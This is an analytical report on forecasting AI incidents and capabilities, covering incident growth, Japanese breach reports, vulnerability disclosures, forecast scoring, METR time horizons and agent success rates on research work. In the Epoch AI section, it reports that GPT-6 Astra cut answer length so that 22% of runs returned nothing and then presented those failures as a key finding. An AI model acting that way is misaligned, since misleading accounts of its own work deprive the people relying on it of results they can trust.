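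A very simple forecast assumes that incidents grow at the same rate as the year before. AIID incidents grew 56.4% from 2023 to 2024, and repeating that growth gives 364 for 2025. The AI Index counted 362. Assuming no growth would have given 233, which is 36% too low. One success is weak evidence for the method, especially since the forecast misses the other published total for 2025 by 18 incidents instead of two. Repeating the 2025 growth rate gives about 560 incidents for 2026. A more complex equation should at least beat this method over several years.

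### Which predictors matter

Deployment is the best-supported predictor, although these studies mostly assume its effect. An offset with a weight of 1 assumes that incidents rise in proportion to usage. Usage rose 19-fold, so if that assumption were right and nothing else had changed, Trout and colleagues' incident index would have risen 19-fold too. It rose only 3.77-fold, which corresponds to a weight of 0.45 (ln 3.77 / ln 19.26), or about 36% more incidents for each doubling of usage. The smaller rise could mean that AI models became safer, that a smaller share of incidents was recorded, or that the usage index overstated growth. Forecasters with enough data should estimate the weight instead of fixing it at 1.

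For self-driving cars, the number of miles driven is known. The AIID lists 39 incidents for the four years in which Californian test cars drove 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate declined over the period, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Even with a good measure of exposure, there are too few incidents to estimate the trend precisely.

Media attention may matter about as much as the other predictors, but its effect is uncertain. In the deepfake equation, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents (95% interval about 0.85 to 4.2, p = 0.12). That p-value is probably too high, because Abraham and colleagues set c at 1.5 when 0.5 fitted the data better. The incident counts scattered only about half as much as the equation implied, and shrinking the standard error to match would give a p-value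 of roughly 0.03. Even then, incidents could be driving searches, since a shocking deepfake makes people search for the word. Searches are also of limited use for forecasting because next year's search volume isn't known in advance.

None of these studies includes a capability score in its equation. Abraham and colleagues date a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, after adjusting for tools and searches, and link it to better tools becoming available. But when they reran the analysis with other settings, the main break came as early as September 2021, so it is hard to tie to a particular release. Greater capability could also either raise or lower the incident rate. The chatbot case suggests that newer models make fewer dangerous mistakes, but a more capable model can be more useful to a criminal.

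Autonomy is untested as a predictor of incidents too. Trout and colleagues expect agents to create new risks as they take on longer tasks, but they don't estimate how the incident rate changes with task length or the amount of supervision. The studies also leave out training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so they don't show whether either predicts incidents once the amount of use is known.

Use, capability, autonomy and press interest have all grown since 2022, so their coefficients in a single yearly or monthly series would be as hard to separate as those for compute and better methods. A better test would follow several developers over the same months and record incidents, use, capability and agent hours for each. Comparing developers within the same month would remove the effect of changes common to all of them, including most changes in press interest.

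### Breach reports in Japan

Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The daily rate rose at least 7.8-fold, from at most 6.7 reports to 51.9. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 163 reports for May and 303 for September, so October's daily rate was about 10 times May's and five times September's.

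Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so press interest affects this series less than it affects the AIID. But reports can increase even if attacks do not. When attackers break into a cloud provider, many of its customers may each have to report a breach. If half of October's reports came from such cases, the rest would still arrive at nearly four times the highest possible spring rate. News of large breaches may also have led companies to check their systems and find older intrusions.

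A separate count of leaks rose much less. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports a survey by MM Research Institute that found 454 leaks from January to September, up 49% on a year earlier, and 485 by 13 October. The average rose from 1.7 leaks a day through September to 2.4 a day in early October, a 1.4-fold increase. The surveys may define and date leaks differently, but a forecaster using this series would not have seen an explosive rise in October.

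Neither series shows how many of the attacks used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many are "thought to be" AI-assisted. In Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản liên tiếp xảy ra rò rỉ dữ liệu* (2026), an expert at the security company Trend Micro describes signs of possible AI use in some attacks, such as attempts to exploit several weaknesses at once. Experts quoted in An Ninh Thủ Đô's *Nhật Bản báo động làn sóng rò rỉ dữ liệu* (2026) instead attribute most of the breaches to known flaws, wrong settings or weak access controls. Both accounts can be true because AI can help an attacker find known flaws in more companies more quickly. To measure AI's share, investigators would have to record for each breach whether they looked for evidence of AI use and whether they found any.

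### Vulnerability disclosures after Claude Mythos

The evidence for AI's role is stronger for software flaws, but the number of CVEs (public records of individual security flaws in software or hardware) does not measure harm. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 2 July, found that 21 major organisations had disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. A later update put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500. It also raised the old record from 440 to 490, so June's figure became 3.2 times the record and July's 5.1 times.

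Anthropic had given the model to companies such as Microsoft and Google to find flaws in their own products, and by late May it said they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. This provides a direct mechanism for the rise, which the Japanese figures lack. The rise was also smaller outside this group. The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 4,125 high and critical flaws in June across all reporting organisations, only 1.4 times March's 2,926. The monthly figure reached 7,995 by November.

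Some of the increase probably comes from more people looking for flaws, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Reporting habits also affect the count. After the Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of ordinary bug fixes. The data also uses publication dates, which may be long after discovery, and many of the flaws that Mythos found were still unpublished in July.

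A software flaw causes harm only if someone exploits it. When a company finds and patches a flaw before attackers do, the CVE count rises by one and the number of future attacks may fall. Publication can also help attackers, who can then target customers who have not yet installed the patch. The coefficient on CVEs in an equation for cyberattacks could therefore be positive or negative, and it could change as companies get faster at installing patches. To estimate it, a forecaster would need to know how many of the published flaws attackers exploited and how long each affected system stayed unpatched.

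## Checking forecasts against later results

Capability forecasts have a longer record than forecasts of incident rates, which are too new to have much of one. Later scores can show which capability forecasting methods worked, but a fair check needs a prediction specific enough to be proven wrong and a measure that hasn't changed since the forecast. Many published forecasts lack one or the other.

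### Scoring a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to measure how far a single predicted number is from the result. For quantities that grow by doubling, such as the time horizon, the ratio of the result to the forecast is more informative than the difference in hours. A forecast of 20 hours is one doubling too low if the result is 40 hours, and so is a forecast of 5 hours if the result is 10.

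Forecasters check their intervals by coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the actual result. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should have about 90% coverage. A short record is a weak test, because a calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent 90% forecasts will still miss at least two of them 26% of the time. Intervals can also achieve high coverage by being too wide to be useful. An interval from one minute to a century, for example, would always contain the longest time horizon of any model. Upper limits have the same problem. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used its time-horizon trend to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the next six months. If later models stay below that limit, it may have been accurate or simply set too high.

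A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state what they believe. A common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) looks back at forecasts from 14 January 2026, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* also discussed. One was a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. This forecast scores 0.01 if that doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so someone who believes the 10% expects a score of 0.09. Stating 0% or 20% instead would raise their expected score to 0.10.

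Another of the January forecasts was a range for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Quantile loss is a proper scoring rule for forecasts of this kind:

loss = q · (y − f) if y is above f, and (1 − q) · (f − y) if y is below f

Here f is the forecast for quantile q and y is the result, both as base-2 logarithms of hours, so the loss is in doublings. For the 80th percentile, each doubling by which the result exceeds the forecast adds 0.8 to the loss, and each doubling by which it falls short adds 0.2. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by giving the number they think the result has a one-in-five chance of exceeding.

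A score also needs a baseline, which here is the trend from 2019 to 2025. According to the post, that trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. The table shows scores for both forecasts against a provisional result of 40 hours, because METR's November update credited GPT-6 Astra with tasks of about one work week. The spread around the trend is assumed to be proportionally the same as the spread around the January median.

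| | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast | 15 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | |
| Loss | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Naive trend | 12.5 hours | 20 hours | 33.3 hours | |
| Loss | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.05 |

The January forecast has a 38% lower loss than the naive trend. If progress had stopped at the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the naive trend would have had the lower loss, at 0.71 compared with 1.11 for the forecast. One result can't show that the forecaster has skill, because anyone who had guessed slightly above the trend would have beaten it this year.

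### Why the index has to be frozen

Scores can change after a forecast even if the AI models don't. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two-point difference between Fable 5.1's scores equals about seven weeks of progress at the current pace. A forecast that Fable 5.1 would score at least 165 would have been wrong under the first score but right under the second.

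Changes to the measured time horizon can be much larger. Suppose someone predicted in early 2025 that GPT-5 would have a horizon of 150 minutes. On METR's first set of tasks, the measured horizon was 138 minutes, so the forecast was 9% too high. On the second set, it was 214 minutes, so the same forecast was 30% too low.

A forecaster should save the scores as they stood on the forecast date and state which version of the index will decide the result. If that version no longer exists when the forecast comes due, someone has to convert between versions, and the conversion may be ambiguous. METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%. A 24-hour forecast on the old tasks would become 37 hours on the new ones using GPT-5's increase, or 27 hours using Claude Opus 4.5's.

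Epoch AI's trend line gives an ECI of 170 for 1 January 2027. Epoch AI fitted the line to scores from before it moved to a Bayesian method in November, so a fair check needs a January score calculated the old way. When METR released the second set of tasks, it also expected to keep changing its evaluations.

### The record so far

Extrapolating by date gave accurate forecasts at first. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025 and later found that AI models released over the rest of that year improved at a rate consistent with it. However, the rate METR estimated for the period since 2024 alone was already much faster.

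The January 2026 forecast soon looked too low to its author. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but the model's results on individual tasks were also impressive. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The author, who had by then joined METR, raised the end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

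It isn't yet clear which guess was better. If the horizon is 40 hours, the January median is 0.7 doublings too low and the revised guess of 100 hours is 1.3 doublings too high. The revised guess is closer if the horizon is above 49 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, the best AI model at the end of December would have a horizon of around 80 hours, which would make the revised guess closer.

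The January forecast missed mainly because its slope was too low. The table extends five of METR's published trends from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to the end of 2026. It starts from METR's estimates for that model, which are 289 minutes on the first set of tasks and 320 minutes on the second.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
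| First tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| First tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |
| Second tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Second tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 multiplies the forecast by 2.4 on the first set of tasks and 2.7 on the second. Changing the set of tasks matters less, multiplying the forecast by 1.7 or 2.0, depending on the start year. The January forecaster knew that the recent pace might be faster but added only about four hours to allow for it. METR published the second set of tasks two weeks after that forecast, so the forecaster could not have used the last two rows.

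Forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development were also too low. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial one. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was later about 2×, mostly due to AI, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3×. The forecasts may have been too low partly because they omitted a predictor, the extra R&D compute that a company buys as a result of AI's help.

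*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, was too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports that its fast version had AI models completing months-long software tasks by now. METR's November figure of one work week is about two doublings short of even one month, or seven months behind at the current pace. Zvi puts the measured speed-up of research several months ahead of the scenario. Checking only one of these measures would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the scenario as a whole. The project has since revised its forecasts, and its 2026 update relies less on the time horizon. New forecasts should draw on those revisions, but the scenario should still be scored against its original dates.

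Some predictions are too vague to score. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed. In October, the company's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, which would meet the goal if an intern only has to succeed sometimes, but not if it has to succeed half the time.

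These cases may make forecasts look worse than they typically are, because people tend to revisit a forecast publicly when it has gone badly wrong.

### Success on real research tasks

Benchmark forecasts can be accurate and still be a poor guide to work inside companies. The best public data on that work come from OpenAI, which published success rates by task length in September and November 2026. For the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. According to Naam, OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so forecasters should check where the two series overlap before joining them.

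The November report estimates that agents working on their own succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run AI models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test AI models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

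Because of these differences, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring tasks and the hardest coding tasks, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, average success rises from 36% to 57%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes in the task mix may explain part of the gain. This is a serious concern because the September report found that agents' work in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August.

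Google has published less, but the section headings of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) state that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research and development end to end, and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Gemini 4 Argon had the same ECI score as Claude Fable 5.1 in October, yet METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The companies may define acceleration differently, but the ECI score alone would not have predicted the difference in reported acceleration.

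### Naam's case against the charts

To compare benchmark charts with real work, Naam converts capability scores into 80% time horizons at about five ECI points per doubling. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the 16 minutes he estimates after an adjustment, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times his estimate of nine minutes.

The adjustment allows for failures that the agent didn't cause, either because a researcher set an ambiguous or impossible task or because a tool broke. This is reasonable, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to succeed on all the rest. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the figures of 16 and nine minutes are not strictly comparable.

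OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The estimates below assume that all tasks in a group sit at the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and they come from a logistic curve drawn through the two success rates. The range given for each estimate shows the effect of rounding in the published percentages.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
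| 50% horizon | 51 minutes (43–58) | 133 minutes (126–140) | 2.6× (2.2–3.3×) |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes (9–17) | 16 minutes (13–21) | 1.3× (0.8–2.3×) |

The October estimate for the 80% horizon matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes the adjustment and this one doesn't. If 10% of the tasks in both groups were impossible, the estimate would rise to 26 minutes, and if 20% were, it would rise to 44 minutes. Nine hours is still 12 times the 44-minute estimate. The gap is also large at a 50% success rate, where the estimated horizon is 2.2 hours and METR's benchmark figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times that, so the choice of a strict success rate doesn't fully explain it.

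Differences in the human times could explain much of the rest. Naam acknowledges that METR's testers might take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. A tenfold correction would shrink his gaps from 33× and 41× to 3.3× and 4.1×. The classifier's time estimates for OpenAI's tasks may also be wrong, and random errors in them would flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon.

The gap in level matters less for forecasting if both horizons grow at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or less than two years at one doubling every 131 days. Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the charts predict is therefore more important. The table is consistent with that claim but can't establish it. From March to October, the central estimate for the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 19 months, but because of rounding alone, the actual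 change could be anything from a decline to more than a doubling. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but well within the range of past benchmark trends.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how long a task AI can reliably complete at work. The evidence that the gap between the two keeps widening is weaker, because it depends on the success rate and on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. In an OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal AI model to a mid-career engineer with an AI model from 2024.

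### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results on the same points as an employee's work, where 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to AI. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the points it earned may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

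The next round produced a more direct test of the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six AI models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. A forecaster with only their ECI scores would have expected similar results. The study covers a few tasks at one organisation, so the exact gap may not carry over to other work. But Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback from users of GPT-6.2 Astra, who found that it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted.

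Agents show a similar weakness in open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing resources. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents' logs are better evidence because they record failures of judgement that an automatically scored benchmark would rarely test for.

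None of these studies yet provides a long enough series to extrapolate. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, comes closest. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Repeating such a test on the same projects would give forecasters a trend in real work to compare with the ECI.

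Epoch AI's study shows how easily removing tasks can hide that trend. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once AI can do it, later rounds will keep finding that AI meets the standard on none of the remaining tasks, even if it has taken over much of the work. Keeping solved tasks in the score alongside any new ones would avoid this.
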